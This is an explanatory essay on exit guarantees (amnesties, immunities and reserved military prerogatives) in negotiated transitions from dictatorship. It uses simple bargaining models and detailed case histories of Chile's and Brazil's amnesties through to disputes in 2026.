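# Amnesties and Reserved Military Powers as the Price of a Negotiated Exit from Power

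## What do outgoing rulers ask for, and why is it hard to promise?

Many dictatorships end by agreement, and the outgoing rulers usually ask for protection first. In Chile, General Augusto Pinochet's military government gave way in 1990 to an elected president, Patricio Aylwin, who accepted the amnesty that the military had already granted itself. In an interview reported in *Can Justice be Traded for Democracy?* (Foxcroft, 2017), Aylwin called this the only way to guarantee democracy and stability.

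An *exit guarantee* is a promise of protection that rulers receive in return for leaving power. Such promises are common. Of the 80 transitions to democracy since 1945, 39 ran under a constitution that the outgoing regime had written, according to a count by the political scientists Michael Albertus and Victor Menaldo cited in *A Theory of Elite-Initiated Democratization, Illustrated With the Case of Myanmar* (Fearon and Francois 2026). Burke-White (2001), in *Reframing Impunity*, found at least fourteen states on four continents that had declared amnesties or passed immunity laws for past regimes since the mid-1970s.

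### What the guarantees protect

Some guarantees protect individuals. An *amnesty* is a legal act that bars prosecution or punishment for a class of past crimes, and a *self-amnesty* is one that a regime grants to its own members. Immunity shields a particular person, often because of an office or seat he holds. Exile takes him out of reach of the courts at home. Amnesties vary in form and scope. Burke-White's examples range from dictators' decrees to proper acts of parliament, and some cover selected groups while others cover a country's whole population.

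Other guarantees protect the armed forces as an institution. The generals may ask for a minimum defence budget, for soldiers to be tried in military rather than civilian courts, or for *command autonomy*, the freedom to choose, promote and direct their own commanders without civilian consent. Honduras's 1957 constitution granted much of this. It let the military choose the chief of the armed forces, keep control of command and exclude the president from parts of the budget.

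Outgoing rulers have also asked for political influence after the handover, through appointed seats in parliament and vetoes over changes to the constitution. The seats can themselves provide the veto, as in Myanmar, where the 2008 constitution gave military officers a quarter of the seats in parliament, enough to block any amendment.

A *military prerogative* is a power or privilege that the armed forces hold, by law or custom, against elected civilians. The political scientist Alfred Stepan listed eleven. A *reserved domain* is an area of policy that elected governments may not decide, such as defence budgets or military promotions. The two overlap. If generals alone decide who becomes a general, they hold a prerogative, and promotions are a reserved domain.

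How well a guarantee works depends partly on who has to uphold it. An amnesty protects an officer only as long as judges apply it and legislators leave it alone, whereas officers exercise command autonomy themselves whenever they fill a post.

### Who inside the regime wants a deal

The members of a regime rarely agree on whether to bargain. O'Donnell and Schmitter (1986), in *Transitions from Authoritarian Rule*, an early comparative study of how dictatorships in Latin America and southern Europe ended, divide them into hard-liners and soft-liners. Hard-liners believe authoritarian rule can and should go on. Some of them only want to keep their posts and their share of the spoils, and would accept the right offer. The core of the group thinks it has a mission to fight the disorders of democracy. Soft-liners may have been just as ready to use force at the start, but now believe the regime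 will soon need elections of some sort. O'Donnell and Schmitter claim that every transition begins, directly or indirectly, with important divisions of this kind.

Outgoing officers also fear trial, and how many have reason to depends on who did the killing. In Brazil and Chile, more or less specialised units carried out the worst acts, so most officers could say they had no direct part in them. In Argentina and Uruguay, the armed forces as an institution carried out the repression, through many of their operational units, so far more officers had something to fear. O'Donnell and Schmitter expect the people most exposed to oppose any transition and, if they cannot stop it, to insist on "iron-clad guarantees" that nobody will investigate the past.

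Adam Przeworski adds attitudes to risk. In his working paper *Some Problems in the Study of the Transition to Democracy*, hard-liners are insensitive to risk and soft-liners try to avoid it. He also assumes that a member's gain from backing change depends on how many others back it, so an officer who would follow a hundred colleagues into negotiations may see no point in going first.

### The ruler's side of the bargain

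The choice can be put as a simple inequality. Let S be what staying in power is worth to the rulers, G the value of leaving with the promise kept, and P the value of leaving and then suffering betrayal. Let q be the chance that the other side keeps its promise. The rulers leave if

qG + (1 − q)P ≥ S

which is the same as saying that q must be at least (S − P) / (G − P).

In an invented example, a protected exit is worth 60 to the rulers, staying is worth 40, and a betrayed exit that ends in prison is worth −40. For them to accept the deal, the probability q that the promise is kept must be at least 80/100, or 0.8. They would therefore refuse if they saw a one in four chance of betrayal, even though they much prefer a protected exit to staying.

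Officers considering the same offer need different levels of confidence that it will be kept. An officer who committed no abuses might lose only his privileges if the promise fails, so his P is 0 and he needs a q of about 0.67. For a man who ran a torture centre, P might be −140, and he needs a q of 0.9. This is one reason soft-liners and hard-liners can reasonably disagree about the same draft agreement.

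A more generous promise lowers the required q, from 0.8 to 0.67 if G rises from 60 to 80. But it is also harder to believe, because the more money or power the new government gives up, the more it stands to gain by taking it back.

This is the *commitment problem*, the difficulty of making a promise believable when the one who makes it will later gain by breaking it. Before the handover, the opposition needs the rulers' consent and has strong reason to offer a lot. Once it takes power, it controls the treasury, the police and lawmaking, and no longer needs that consent. Victims want trials, and ministers want to spend the defence budget on other things. The rulers foresee this while still in office, so they set q low and stay in power, even when the deal would have left both sides better off.

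No court can enforce a pact between an outgoing ruler and the government that succeeds him. *Settling Old Scores* (Sutter 1995) starts from this problem and argues that if the new government can punish the former ruler, the pact is worthless to him and no peaceful transition takes place. Exile doesn't solve the problem, since the host country may also find a reason to go back on its word. Barbara Geddes wrote in a 1999 survey of the field, quoted by Fearon and Francois, that much of departing dictators' bargaining power "disappears the minute they leave office."

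A promise can also fail even when the person who made it was sincere. *Transitional Justice in Argentina and Chile* (Acuña 2006) describes a secret deal between Argentina's elected president, Raúl Alfonsín, and the military leadership, in which the officers would hand over about thirty of their own for trial and the president would pardon them by 1989. The officers named only nine, and Alfonsín could not keep the trials within the agreed limits because Congress and the courts acted independently of him. So q has to account for judges, legislators and future presidents, most of whom took no part in the negotiations.

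### The government's side

A new government keeps its promise as long as the harm it would suffer from breaking it, through a coup or serious unrest, is greater than the gain. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that the gain is 5 and that the harm starts at 20 and falls by 10% a year, as old commanders retire and the public gets used to elections. After thirteen years the harm is 5.08, still slightly above the gain. In the fourteenth year it falls to 4.57, and the promise fails.

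Military prerogatives slow the decline in the army's threat. Civilians normally weaken that threat by reforming the army and by promoting officers who owe nothing to the old regime, but command autonomy prevents the second. A protected budget keeps the forces equipped and paid. If such privileges cut the yearly decline from 10% to 5%, the promise in the example lasts until the twenty-eighth year. Doubling the starting cost to 40, with the decline left at 10%, makes it last only until the twentieth. On these numbers, an outgoing junta should care more about how slowly its threat declines than about how large it is at the handover.

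Fourteen years of protection may seem ample to a general of seventy, but a captain of thirty who carried out the orders will be only forty-four when it runs out. This is a reason to expect trouble from an army's middle ranks even after its top commanders have signed.

Sutter is fairly optimistic about soldiers because a military government keeps the power to intervene after it hands over, so it can make the other side comply. A civilian dictator has no such power unless the army is willing to act for him. The prospects are worse still for the leader of a *personalist regime*, in which one person holds the power and no party or officer corps will remain to protect him afterwards.

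Fearon and Francois think the threat of a coup is not enough to protect the deal, even for an army. They object that Sutter, like the fourteen-year example, treats a breach as all or nothing. A real government can take back its concessions a little at a time, always leaving the army slightly better off than if it tried a coup. Since the army's chances of retaking power drop once it is out of office, trying a coup is worth less to it than staying in power would have been, so the army ends up worse off than if it had stayed.

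Suppose, with invented numbers, that control of the state in their model is worth 1 a year and that everyone values next year at nine-tenths of this one, so permanent control is worth 10. The dictatorship survives each year with probability 0.95, and a revolution would permanently halve the state's yearly value. Staying is then worth 6.55 to the army, and the opposition's prospects under dictatorship are worth 1.72. The remaining 1.72 is the expected loss from revolution, which a peaceful handover would avoid, leaving that amount for the two sides to share. But suppose that once the army leaves office, its chance of seizing power is only nine-tenths of its chance of holding it. A coup attempt is then worth 5.90, so the elected government needs to concede only 5.90. The army stays because that is less than 6.55. In the model this happens however small the loss of strength, and a paper constitution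 does not change it.

Outgoing rulers can protect themselves by keeping direct control of part of the state's income and powers, through ministries they staff, companies they own and territory they patrol. Parliament can pass a law about these things, but the law has no effect until somebody enforces it against armed men. Civilians would have to start that fight, and if it is risky enough they will leave the army its share. This works only if the army's strength does not fall too far or too fast after the handover, since otherwise it will prefer to stay in power. The arrangement eventually ends in full democracy or a return to dictatorship. A clear sign that democracy is about to become secure can set off a coup, because the army sees that it has one chance left, so a slow decline in its strength is safer for everyone than a sudden, visible one.

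Foreign aid and investment that arrive with democracy increase the total to be divided, but they do not persuade an army to give up power if it expects the new government to keep all the gains. They can persuade the army only if it already holds its share directly.

*A Theory of Military Dictatorships* (Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni, 2010) examines the period just after the handover, when a young democracy has inherited an army built to repress people. Everyone knows that the government will cut the army down as soon as it can, so it cannot buy loyalty with promises of future pay and has to pay soldiers now. Suppose, using invented figures, that a soldier would get 3 a year under military rule and 1 as an ordinary citizen, and that he values money next year at nine-tenths of the same amount now. An extra 2 a year from next year onwards is then worth 18 to him today. If a coup has a one in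 ten chance of success, he needs 1.8 now not to attempt one. At one in six he needs 3, which in the model is also the most that the treasury can raise per soldier. If the chance is any higher, the government cannot pay him enough, and the army attempts a coup.

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, voters always prefer to pay soldiers when they can afford to. A foreign threat makes democracy safer, because a country that needs its army for defence has its own reasons to keep it strong, and soldiers can therefore believe the promise. Greater inequality makes democracy less safe, because it widens the gap between military and civilian life.

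The three models differ on what the threat of a coup does. In Sutter's, it enforces the bargain. In Acemoglu and colleagues', it determines how much civilians must give the army, which may be more than they can provide. In Fearon and Francois's, it enforces the bargain only when the army also holds something that civilians cannot take away by passing a law. This last model seems the most realistic about how governments break their promises, which they usually do gradually. It is also the least comforting, because the guarantees it recommends leave an elected government with the least power.

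In *Democratic Consolidation in Post-Transitional Settings*, Valenzuela (1990) follows O'Donnell in separating the transition to an elected government from the transition to a democracy that works. Appointed legislators, an army outside the president's control and councils that can review the government's acts may all ease the first transition, but they obstruct the second. Valenzuela warns against reading a quiet decade as success, because elected governments may follow one another peacefully just by never challenging the people with the real power. Przeworski similarly warns in *Democracy and the Market* (1991) that transitions can get stuck in regimes that limit political competition or live under the threat of military intervention.

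O'Donnell and Schmitter give the classic description of a bargain to get the military out of government. The ruler restores basic rights and tolerates some opposition, while moderate opponents agree to avoid violence, to be patient about taking power, and not to seek punishment of officers for past "excesses." O'Donnell and Schmitter call such pacts desirable where possible, but they oppose silence about the gravest crimes. They observe that past crimes are easiest to ignore where there were few of them. Where the crimes are recent and widespread, they think the least bad course is to put the accused on trial, with full legal rights, despite the risk. Their reason is partly practical, since a cover-up would confirm the armed forces' belief that nobody can touch them.

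### Do guarantees bring about the exit?

A serious objection is that rulers often leave because they are weak. If so, a guarantee only reflects how much bargaining power they still had when they left, and did not cause their departure.

Argentina and Chile seem to support the objection, because both militaries gave up power but only the stronger one got a guarantee worth having. Argentina's junta lost its authority when it lost the Falklands/Malvinas war in June 1982 and, in Acuña's account, could find no way back to barracks except through elections. Congress repealed the military's self-amnesty law in December 1983. The Chilean military had not lost a war, could point to economic success, and had the sympathy of more than 40 percent of voters. It left on its own terms, with an amnesty and a long list of privileges.

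The inequality gives the same result. If defeat lowers the value of staying from 40 to −10, the required q falls from 0.8 to 0.3, so a much less credible promise is enough. If staying becomes as bad as betrayal, the rulers will leave without any promise.

Still, this settles only the extreme cases. O'Donnell and Schmitter themselves say that discredited rulers may have to leave with nothing, and that cohesive ones may be able to dictate the terms. Pacts belong to the cases in between, where neither side can impose what it wants. A believable promise could tip the decision there. Geddes doubted that such agreements were enforceable, but still thought the legal guarantees "may well have hastened the transitions."

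A list of transitions cannot settle the question either, because it leaves out rulers who asked for a promise, did not believe the answer and stayed in office. The 39 of 80 transitions that ran under the old regime's constitution show that departing rulers often get to write the rules. They do not show how many other rulers would have left if someone had been able to make them a credible offer.

If a guarantee only reflects the officers' strength, it should weaken at about the same rate as that strength. An amnesty that survives long after the officers have lost the ability to stage a coup would be evidence against this view, as would one that collapses while they still have that ability.

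## How did Chile's military protect itself, and what became of each protection?

Chile comes close to providing that test. Its generals left office in March 1990 with half a dozen protections, which failed at different times and for different reasons. The amnesty began to fail first, while the army still had its command privileges, its funding and its allies in the Senate.

The military had to give up power after a majority of voters refused Pinochet eight more years as president in the plebiscite of October 1988. The constitution of 1980 already set the terms of departure, and Acuña notes that the government saw little need to bargain over them, since the opposition had accepted that constitution in order to compete. The opposition did not press the matter either, because its leaders expected to win enough seats to rewrite the rules and did not want to commit themselves beforehand. A package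 of amendments in 1989 softened the text but left the main protections in place.

### The amnesty decree of 1978

Decree Law 2191, of April 1978, gave amnesty for crimes committed between 11 September 1973, the day of the coup, and 10 March 1978. It excluded crimes such as robbery, rape, fraud and drunk driving, but not murder, torture or the kidnapping of adults. The decree also covered people whom military courts had already convicted, so the government could present it as an act of reconciliation. The government's own agents had the most to gain, because most of the killing fell within those four and a half years. An official truth commission later counted 2,095 political killings and 1,102 disappearances under the dictatorship.

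Because of US pressure, the decree excluded one political crime, the 1976 murder in Washington of Orlando Letelier and his assistant. Letelier had been foreign minister under Salvador Allende, the president whom the coup overthrew.

For most of the 1990s the amnesty protected officers from prosecution. When a civilian judge accused an officer of a crime from the years the amnesty covered, the case passed to a military court, which closed it. The military government had appointed most of the Supreme Court's judges, and in August 1990 the Court refused to declare the amnesty decree inapplicable. President Aylwin could fill vacancies on the Court only from lists of five names that the Court drew up.

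The government did not have the votes to repeal the amnesty, and repeal might not have achieved much anyway. Criminal law normally gives a defendant the benefit of the mildest law in force since the act, so an amnesty can keep protecting people after a parliament abolishes it.

### The Senate arithmetic of 1990

The constitution set aside nine Senate seats for appointed members, who served for eight years. The National Security Council, which included the military commanders, chose four of them, one retired chief each from the army, the navy, the air force and the Carabineros, the national police. The Supreme Court chose two of its own former judges and a former comptroller general, the state's chief auditor. The president chose a former minister and a former university rector. The outgoing side controlled all nine of the first appointments. Any former president who had served six years without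 a break also received a seat for life. Pinochet qualified, but Aylwin did not because he served only one four-year term.

In the election of December 1989 Aylwin's coalition, the Concertación, won 22 of the 38 elected seats and the right won 16. The nine appointees turned a majority of 22 to 16 into a minority of 22 to 25. (Acuña gives the size of the Senate as forty-five, but thirty-eight and nine make forty-seven.)

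Chile also required larger majorities for more sensitive subjects. Organic laws, which included the statute on the armed forces, needed four-sevenths of all senators. Constitutional amendments needed three-fifths, or two-thirds if they changed the chapters on the armed forces or the National Security Council. The table compares the Senate of 1990 with one made up only of elected members, assuming that every senator votes and that the coalition's 22 stay together.

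| Type of measure | Votes needed of 47 | Coalition's position | Votes needed of 38 | Coalition's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary law | 24 | 2 short | 20 | 2 to spare |
| Organic law | 27 | 5 short | 22 | exactly enough |
| Constitutional amendment | 29 | 7 short | 23 | 1 short |
| Amendment of the military chapters | 32 | 10 short | 26 | 4 short |

Without the appointed senators, Aylwin could have rewritten the statute on the armed forces with only his own side's votes. His 69 of 120 deputies were also just enough for the four-sevenths majority needed in the lower house. He would have needed only one opposition senator to abolish the appointed seats if the appointees had had no vote, but with them in place he needed seven. Bills to abolish the seats failed through the 1990s.

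The right's 16 elected seats already overstated its support. Each Senate district elected two members, and a list won both seats only if it got twice the votes of its nearest rival, so a third of the vote was usually enough to win half the seats. In western Santiago, Jaime Guzmán, who had advised Pinochet on the constitution, won a seat with about 17 percent of the vote, while Ricardo Lagos, a future president, lost with about 30 percent.

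These rules benefited the right-wing parties more than the army, because they gave the parties a veto over taxes, labour law and all other legislation. The army got protection as a by-product. In 1991, for example, the government tried to use the truth commission's report to speed up judicial reform. The right resisted, and after terrorists murdered Guzmán that April, debate moved to internal security and much of the reform failed.

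### Commanders the president could not dismiss

The president chose each commander-in-chief from the five most senior officers of his service, but could not remove him for four years without the National Security Council's agreement. After 1989 the Council had eight voting members, four of them the heads of the three services and the Carabineros, so the four civilians could at best tie a vote against them. The Council could also send formal warnings to the president and Congress, and it named some of the judges on the Constitutional Tribunal. A temporary clause let Pinochet stay on as head of the army until March 1998.

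Three confrontations tested this arrangement. In May 1993 soldiers in full combat gear, with armoured vehicles, surrounded the army's headquarters in Santiago without telling the government. Acuña connects this to the courts. A judge had traced Letelier's murder to the leaders of the DINA, Pinochet's first secret police, and had indicted its former head, General Manuel Contreras, and his deputy. Another court had ordered the arrest of a serving officer, and the press had just reported that an inquiry into army payments to Pinochet's son was reopening. In response, Aylwin proposed ending the trials quickly in exchange for information about the victims, but his coalition split over the plan.

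The following year a judge accused senior police officers of obstructing the inquiry into the murder of three Communists in 1985, well after the amnesty's closing date. President Eduardo Frei, Aylwin's successor, told the head of the Carabineros, Rodolfo Stange, to resign. Stange refused, and the government could not remove him. The interior minister eventually lost his job instead. A military court later dropped the remaining charges.

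The government eventually got its way in the third case. In May 1995 the Supreme Court upheld Contreras's seven-year sentence for the one crime that the amnesty excluded. He announced from his farm, where soldiers were guarding him, that he would not go to jail. He spent part of the next five months in a naval hospital, and in October he went to Punta Peuco, a prison that the government had built for convicted officers. The army delayed his punishment and embarrassed two presidents, but it did not use force to save him.

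### How judges emptied the amnesty

The Supreme Court's membership changed before its rulings did. A 1997 reform enlarged the court from seventeen judges to twenty-one, enforced retirement at seventy-five and gave the Senate a say in appointments. Several judges from the Pinochet years left.

The argument that then undid the amnesty was that kidnapping is a *continuing crime*, which in law goes on until the victim reappears, alive or dead. More than a thousand of the dictatorship's victims had never reappeared, so their kidnappings had legally continued past 10 March 1978, when the amnesty's cover stopped, and the time limit for prosecution had not begun to run. The Supreme Court accepted this argument in July 1999 in the "Caravan of Death" case, about a squad of officers who had toured provincial prisons by helicopter in 1973, killing political prisoners. In November 2004 it upheld the conviction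 of Contreras and others for the disappearance of Miguel Ángel Sandoval, a young tailor.

Defence lawyers called the theory of continuing kidnapping a fiction, and it partly was, since nobody supposed that Contreras was still holding a man his agents had seized in 1975. Its defenders replied that the prosecution could not prove a death without a body, and the people who knew where the bodies were would not tell. The doctrine also had an ugly side effect, because an officer who revealed a grave would help to date the death and could bring the case back under the amnesty. It did nothing for families whose relatives' bodies had been found at the time.

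In December 2006, Chile's Supreme Court held that neither an amnesty nor a time limit could cover crimes against humanity. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights had ruled against Chile in the Almonacid case less than three months earlier. The amnesty decree remained law but had very little effect after the Supreme Court's decision.

Many of the guilty still did not go to prison. *From Amnesty to Accountability*, a World Politics Review article from the mid-2010s, reports that over 1,300 people had been tried or were on trial in Chile, but only 64 were then serving sentences in prison. Many of those cases had not finished, but from 2007 the Supreme Court also often treated the passage of time as a reason for leniency and cut sentences to lengths that convicts could serve outside prison. This restored part of the immunity that judges had taken away from officers.

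Military courts lost jurisdiction more slowly. A December 2010 law stopped them from trying civilians, but Kyle and Reiter found in *Militarized Justice in New Democracies* that, as of 2013, the courts could still try military personnel for any crime. A 2016 law removed cases with civilian victims from their jurisdiction.

### Pinochet's arrest in London

Pinochet gave up command of the army in March 1998 and took his seat as a senator for life the next day. In October he travelled to London for minor surgery, and on the 16th British police arrested him at the request of a Spanish judge, Baltasar Garzón. Chilean victims and human-rights groups had brought a complaint in Spain in 1996, and Garzón argued that no time limit or amnesty could apply to crimes against humanity.

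The case then turned on whether Pinochet, as a former head of state, could claim immunity. The High Court in London ruled that he could. On 25 November the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided by three votes to two that he could not. It set that decision aside in December because one of the judges, Lord Hoffmann, had ties to Amnesty International. A second panel also rejected the immunity claim in March 1999, but narrowed the charges essentially to torture after late 1988. A magistrate approved extradition that October. After doctors examined Pinochet, the British government judged him unfit for trial, and in March 2000 he flew home to a military parade after nearly seventeen months in detention.

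Chile's government, a coalition of Pinochet's old opponents, worked for his return throughout his detention in London. It argued that Chilean courts should judge Chilean crimes, and asked the Supreme Court to appoint one of its members to the case. The Court declined, saying that earlier rulings had placed the crimes under the amnesty. But the government could not easily drop its argument once he was back. In August 2000 the Supreme Court confirmed, by fourteen votes to six, that he had lost his immunity as a senator. A judge charged him over the Caravan of Death, but in 2001 the courts suspended the case because of dementia. He resigned his seat in 2002 and died in December 2006 with several prosecutions pending and no convictions.

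The military's protections had begun to weaken before Pinochet was arrested in London in October 1998. The courts were reformed in 1997, the first Chilean complaint against him was filed in January 1998, and in September 1998 the Supreme Court reopened a disappearance case that lower courts had closed under the amnesty. The arrest seems to have removed the fear of him. He had warned that no one would touch his soldiers, yet he spent well over a year in custody abroad. His supporters filled the streets, and the armed forces issued angry statements and threatened to suspend a purchase of submarines from Spanish shipyards, but they did not surround any buildings with troops.

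In 1999 the amnesty was failing, even though the president still could not dismiss a commander, the military budget still had a guaranteed minimum and the appointed senators still held their seats. This fits poorly with the view that a guarantee lasts only as long as the strength behind it. The army could still threaten the government but had become less willing to do so for retired men. Many serving officers had been cadets or lieutenants in the worst years and had little reason to risk their careers for Contreras.

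Gallagher (2022), in *The Impact of Amnesty Laws on Civil-Military Relations in Brazil and Chile*, argues that the trials helped bring the army under civilian control. They came one at a time, and each let officers and civilians settle, in practice, how far the army would go to protect its members. This fits the sequence from 1993 to 2000 well, but two countries are weak evidence for a causal claim, and a quieter army also makes trials easier to hold.

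### Why the right voted to end the privileges in 2005

The constitutional reform of 2005, under President Lagos, abolished the appointed and lifetime Senate seats from March 2006. It let the president dismiss a commander by a reasoned decree, after informing both houses of Congress. It also made the National Security Council a purely advisory body that only the president can call. These changes needed votes from the right, which had withheld them for fifteen years.

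By 2005 the appointed Senate seats, which had been worth two dozen reforms to the right in 1990, were about as likely to help the Concertación. When the first eight-year terms ended in 1998, Frei filled two of the nine seats, and in 2000 he took a lifetime seat himself. Lagos, whose term also lasted six years, would have done the same in 2006. The retired commanders appointed in future rounds would be men whom the Concertación's presidents had promoted.

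Pinochet had also become a liability. In 2004 a US Senate inquiry exposed secret accounts he held at Riggs Bank in Washington, which hurt him among supporters who had excused the killings but thought him honest. The same year an official commission documented torture on a large scale, and the army's commander, General Juan Emilio Cheyre, accepted that the army bore responsibility as an institution. The right's presidential candidate had nearly won in 2000 by keeping his distance from Pinochet, and the right could gain more votes by continuing to do so.

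The right gave up what it no longer needed. It kept the two-member districts, which still favoured it, until 2015.

President Sebastián Piñera, a conservative, used the new power over commanders in December 2018, when he removed the head of the Carabineros, Hermes Soto, by decree. Soto had refused to resign after police shot dead a Mapuche farmer, Camilo Catrillanca, and gave false accounts of the killing. Frei could not remove Stange when he refused to resign in 1994. Piñera also called the National Security Council during the mass protests of November 2019, and drew criticism for it, but the commanders there could only advise him.

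### The money

In the last months before the handover, the two sides agreed on a law that barred the military budget from ever falling below its 1989 level. The armed forces would also keep receiving a tenth of what the state copper company, Codelco, earned abroad.

Nobody repealed the spending floor, but it lost its force. It rose with prices but not with the economy, which more than doubled between 1990 and 2005, so the guaranteed sum fell by more than half as a share of national income. Governments were soon spending more than it required. The floor was useful in the early years, when Argentina and Brazil were cutting their forces amid financial crisis and Chilean officers kept high salaries.

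The law that gave the military a share of copper revenue dated from 1958, under an elected president, but the military government had made it much more generous by setting the share at a tenth of Codelco's export sales. Codelco therefore owed the money even in a year when it made no profit. The payments grew after 2003, when Chinese demand drove up the price of copper, and could exceed a billion dollars a year. The three services shared the money for buying weapons, outside the ordinary budget, and Congress had almost no say in how they spent it.

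Congress repealed the copper law in 2019, at the request of Piñera's government. Reporters had revealed in 2015 that army officers were stealing from the copper funds through false invoices, which made secrecy hard to defend. Codelco needed the money for its ageing mines, and the finance ministry had long disliked a share of revenue that rose with the copper price regardless of defence needs. The new law gave the armed forces a multi-year equipment fund, financed through the budget instead. Codelco's payments now go to the treasury and are being phased out.

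By the reasoning of Fearon and Francois, this should have been the hardest protection to take away, because the army received the income directly, with no minister's consent. But officers did not collect it themselves. They relied on Codelco, a state-owned company, to pay it under a statute. Once the political right no longer saw the armed forces as its insurance, nobody with enough votes remained to defend that statute.

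### Sentence cuts in 2026

By Gallagher's account, Chile had prosecuted thousands of members of the military by 2026. The remaining dispute is over how long those convicted must stay in prison. José Antonio Kast, a hard-right president, took office in March 2026, and his justice minister, Fernando Rabat, had been one of Pinochet's lawyers (El Clarín de Chile, *Rabat rebaja condenas a presos de Punta Peuco*, 2026).

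In October reporters found that the ministry had cut the sentences of men convicted of crimes under the dictatorship, using Law 19.856, which takes months off a sentence for outstanding behaviour. El Clarín de Chile's *Caso Rabat* (2026) describes three former agents who went free after cuts of eight, nine and nineteen months. One was a policeman convicted of kidnapping, and another was an air force man convicted of torturing two prisoners. The third had served in the CNI, the secret police that replaced the DINA. His original sentence was ten years and a day, according to 24 Horas' *Rebaja de penas a violadores de DDHH* (2026), so the nineteen-month cut was about a sixth of it.

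Rabat confirmed two of the sentence cuts. In El Mostrador's *Es cierto* (2026), he defends them as lawful and says that such reductions go back twenty years. He argues that the minister must sign once the competent bodies have approved a prisoner's conduct and the prisoner meets the legal conditions. The ministry refused some requests at the start of his term, but he says it changed its reading of the law after courts objected.

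His predecessor, Jaime Gajardo, denies that the two governments did the same thing, saying that he signed only when the Supreme Court ordered him to, whereas the new ministry granted the cuts directly. One prisoner, from the same case as the CNI man, asked for a reduction under the previous government and was refused. When he applied again in 2026, the undersecretary of justice argued in his favour. Alicia Lira, who leads an association of relatives of people executed for political reasons, called the policy a buried pardon. The suspicion is reasonable, but the evidence does not establish a plan to free officers, as even El Clarín de Chile, which is critical of the government, concedes.

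Far more of the public anger was about other prisoners who had benefited from the same law, men convicted of sexually abusing children. The opposition tried to impeach Rabat over both groups. On 30 November the lower house voted 75 to 69 in favour, with nine abstentions, two votes short of the 77 needed, according to CNN Chile's *Cámara rechaza acusación constitucional contra Fernando Rabat* (2026). Five of the nine who abstained belonged to the traditional right's coalition, according to La Prensa Austral's *Rabat reconoce “tranquilidad, pero no satisfacción” tras rechazo de la acusación constitucional* (2026). Rabat kept his post and promised to work to repeal the law he had applied. A Senate committee has backed a motion to repeal it, according to CNN Chile's *Comisión de Seguridad del Senado aprobó moción que deroga el sistema* (2026). The ministry has stopped handling new requests but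 says it cannot undo any of its 59 signed decrees that have become final.

The dispute over pardons is separate and mostly concerns different men. MercoPress' *Sixty deputies ask Kast to pardon officers convicted over the 2019 unrest* (2026) is about police and soldiers who committed crimes during that year's protests. Fuentes (2026) reported in *Kast descarta indultos durante septiembre y profundiza malestar en la derecha* that Kast put the deputies off at the end of August, which annoyed part of his own side. Gómez (2026) reported in *Sabemos que la izquierda se va a oponer” y “otro viraje más* that when Kast returned to the subject two weeks later, lawmakers who support him defended his power to pardon but had reservations about using it for crimes against humanity.

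That reluctance explains the form of the latest proposal. Enrique Bassaletti, a deputy who sits with Kast's Republican Party, wants terminally ill, severely dependent or very old prisoners to serve the rest of their sentences at home. In CNN Chile's *Diputado defiende proyecto que podría beneficiar a condenados por crímenes* (2026), he accepts that these prisoners could include people convicted of crimes against humanity. Convictions would stand, and a judge would decide each case after a hearing in which the victims could take part.

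## Why has Brazil's 1979 amnesty lasted?

Brazil's 1979 amnesty still blocks trials, whereas by 2006 Chilean judges had left their country's 1978 amnesty with very little effect. Yet when the Brazilian army left office in 1985, it had none of the written privileges that Chile's army kept: senators of its own, a guaranteed budget and commanders whom the president could not dismiss. If such privileges kept amnesties in force, Brazil's should have ended first.

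### Who wanted an amnesty in 1979

The regime's opponents called for an amnesty before the regime did. Therezinha Zerbini, the wife of a general who had lost his post for opposing the 1964 coup, founded a women's movement for amnesty in 1975. Prisoners' families, exiles and lawyers then set up committees across Brazil and abroad, under the slogan of a "broad, general and unrestricted" amnesty. They meant it for people the regime had jailed, banished or sacked, and they also wanted the truth about the dead and punishment for torturers.

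President João Figueiredo, the last of the five generals who ruled Brazil, sent Congress his own amnesty bill in June 1979. Law 6,683, of 28 August, gave amnesty for political crimes, and for crimes "connected" with them, committed between 2 September 1961 and 15 August 1979. The period began on the day the previous amnesty's coverage ended.

In ordinary criminal law, two crimes are connected when, for example, someone commits one to carry out or hide the other, as when a rebel robs a bank to buy weapons. The 1979 law defined connected crimes much more broadly, as crimes "of any nature" that were related to political crimes or had a political motive. It did not mention torture, but an interrogator who beat a prisoner to find the rest of her organisation could argue that his crime was related to hers, and the government meant the clause to cover him.

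The law excluded people whom the courts had already convicted of terrorism, robbery, kidnapping or attacks on individuals. This hurt only the opposition, since no court had convicted a torturer. The opposition tried to widen the amnesty and lost the closest vote in the lower house by 206 to 201. About a third of senators owed their seats to an indirect election that the regime had introduced in 1977. Even so, the law let thousands of people return from exile or resume their careers, and most of the excluded prisoners were freed over the next few months because their sentences were shortened.

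In November 1985, eight months after the generals handed power to a civilian president, José Sarney, Congress passed Constitutional Amendment 26, which called the assembly that wrote the present constitution. One paragraph repeated the amnesty for "political or connected crimes" committed in the period the 1979 law covered, but without that law's broad definition of connected crimes. The Supreme Court relied partly on this paragraph when it upheld the amnesty in 2010.

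### The Supreme Court's ruling of 2010

In 2008 Brazil's bar association asked the Supreme Court to declare that the amnesty did not cover common crimes, such as murder and torture, that state agents had committed against opponents. The case is called ADPF 153, from the Portuguese initials for a claim that an act breaches a fundamental rule of the constitution. In December 2009 the defence minister and the three service commanders threatened to resign over a human-rights plan that they thought would reopen the amnesty, and President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva softened the plan.

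On 29 April 2010 the Court rejected the claim by seven votes to two. Eros Grau, who wrote the leading opinion, had been tortured under the dictatorship. The account of the majority's reasoning below comes from the official summary of the ruling, which Justice Flávio Dino copied into his vote in a later case, *Recurso Extraordinário com Agravo 1.501.674 Pará*.

The amnesty was a "measure-law", which settles one particular matter, much as an administrative decision does, and sets no rule for the future. Judges should therefore read it in the context of 1979, not of today. Brazil was then moving from dictatorship to democracy by agreement, and the drafters had sought to protect the agents of repression as well as their opponents. In that setting, "connected" crimes had a wider meaning than usual, and the amnesty was two-sided. The constitution's ban on amnesty for torture dates from 1988 and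 could not undo an amnesty that had already taken effect. The 1985 amendment had also made the amnesty part of the founding act of the new constitutional order, so the amnesty could hardly conflict with the constitution that followed. If society wanted to revise the amnesty, Congress would have to do it.

Ricardo Lewandowski and Carlos Ayres Britto dissented. Lewandowski argued that "connection" kept its technical meaning, which requires some common purpose or link between the offences, and that a torturer did not share a purpose with his victim. He wanted judges to decide case by case whether an agent's crime was political, partly by considering how atrocious it was. Ayres Britto argued that a legislature that means to pardon such crimes must do so openly. He thought the Congress of 1979 had not dared to write the word "torture" in the law, and that the Court should not add it.

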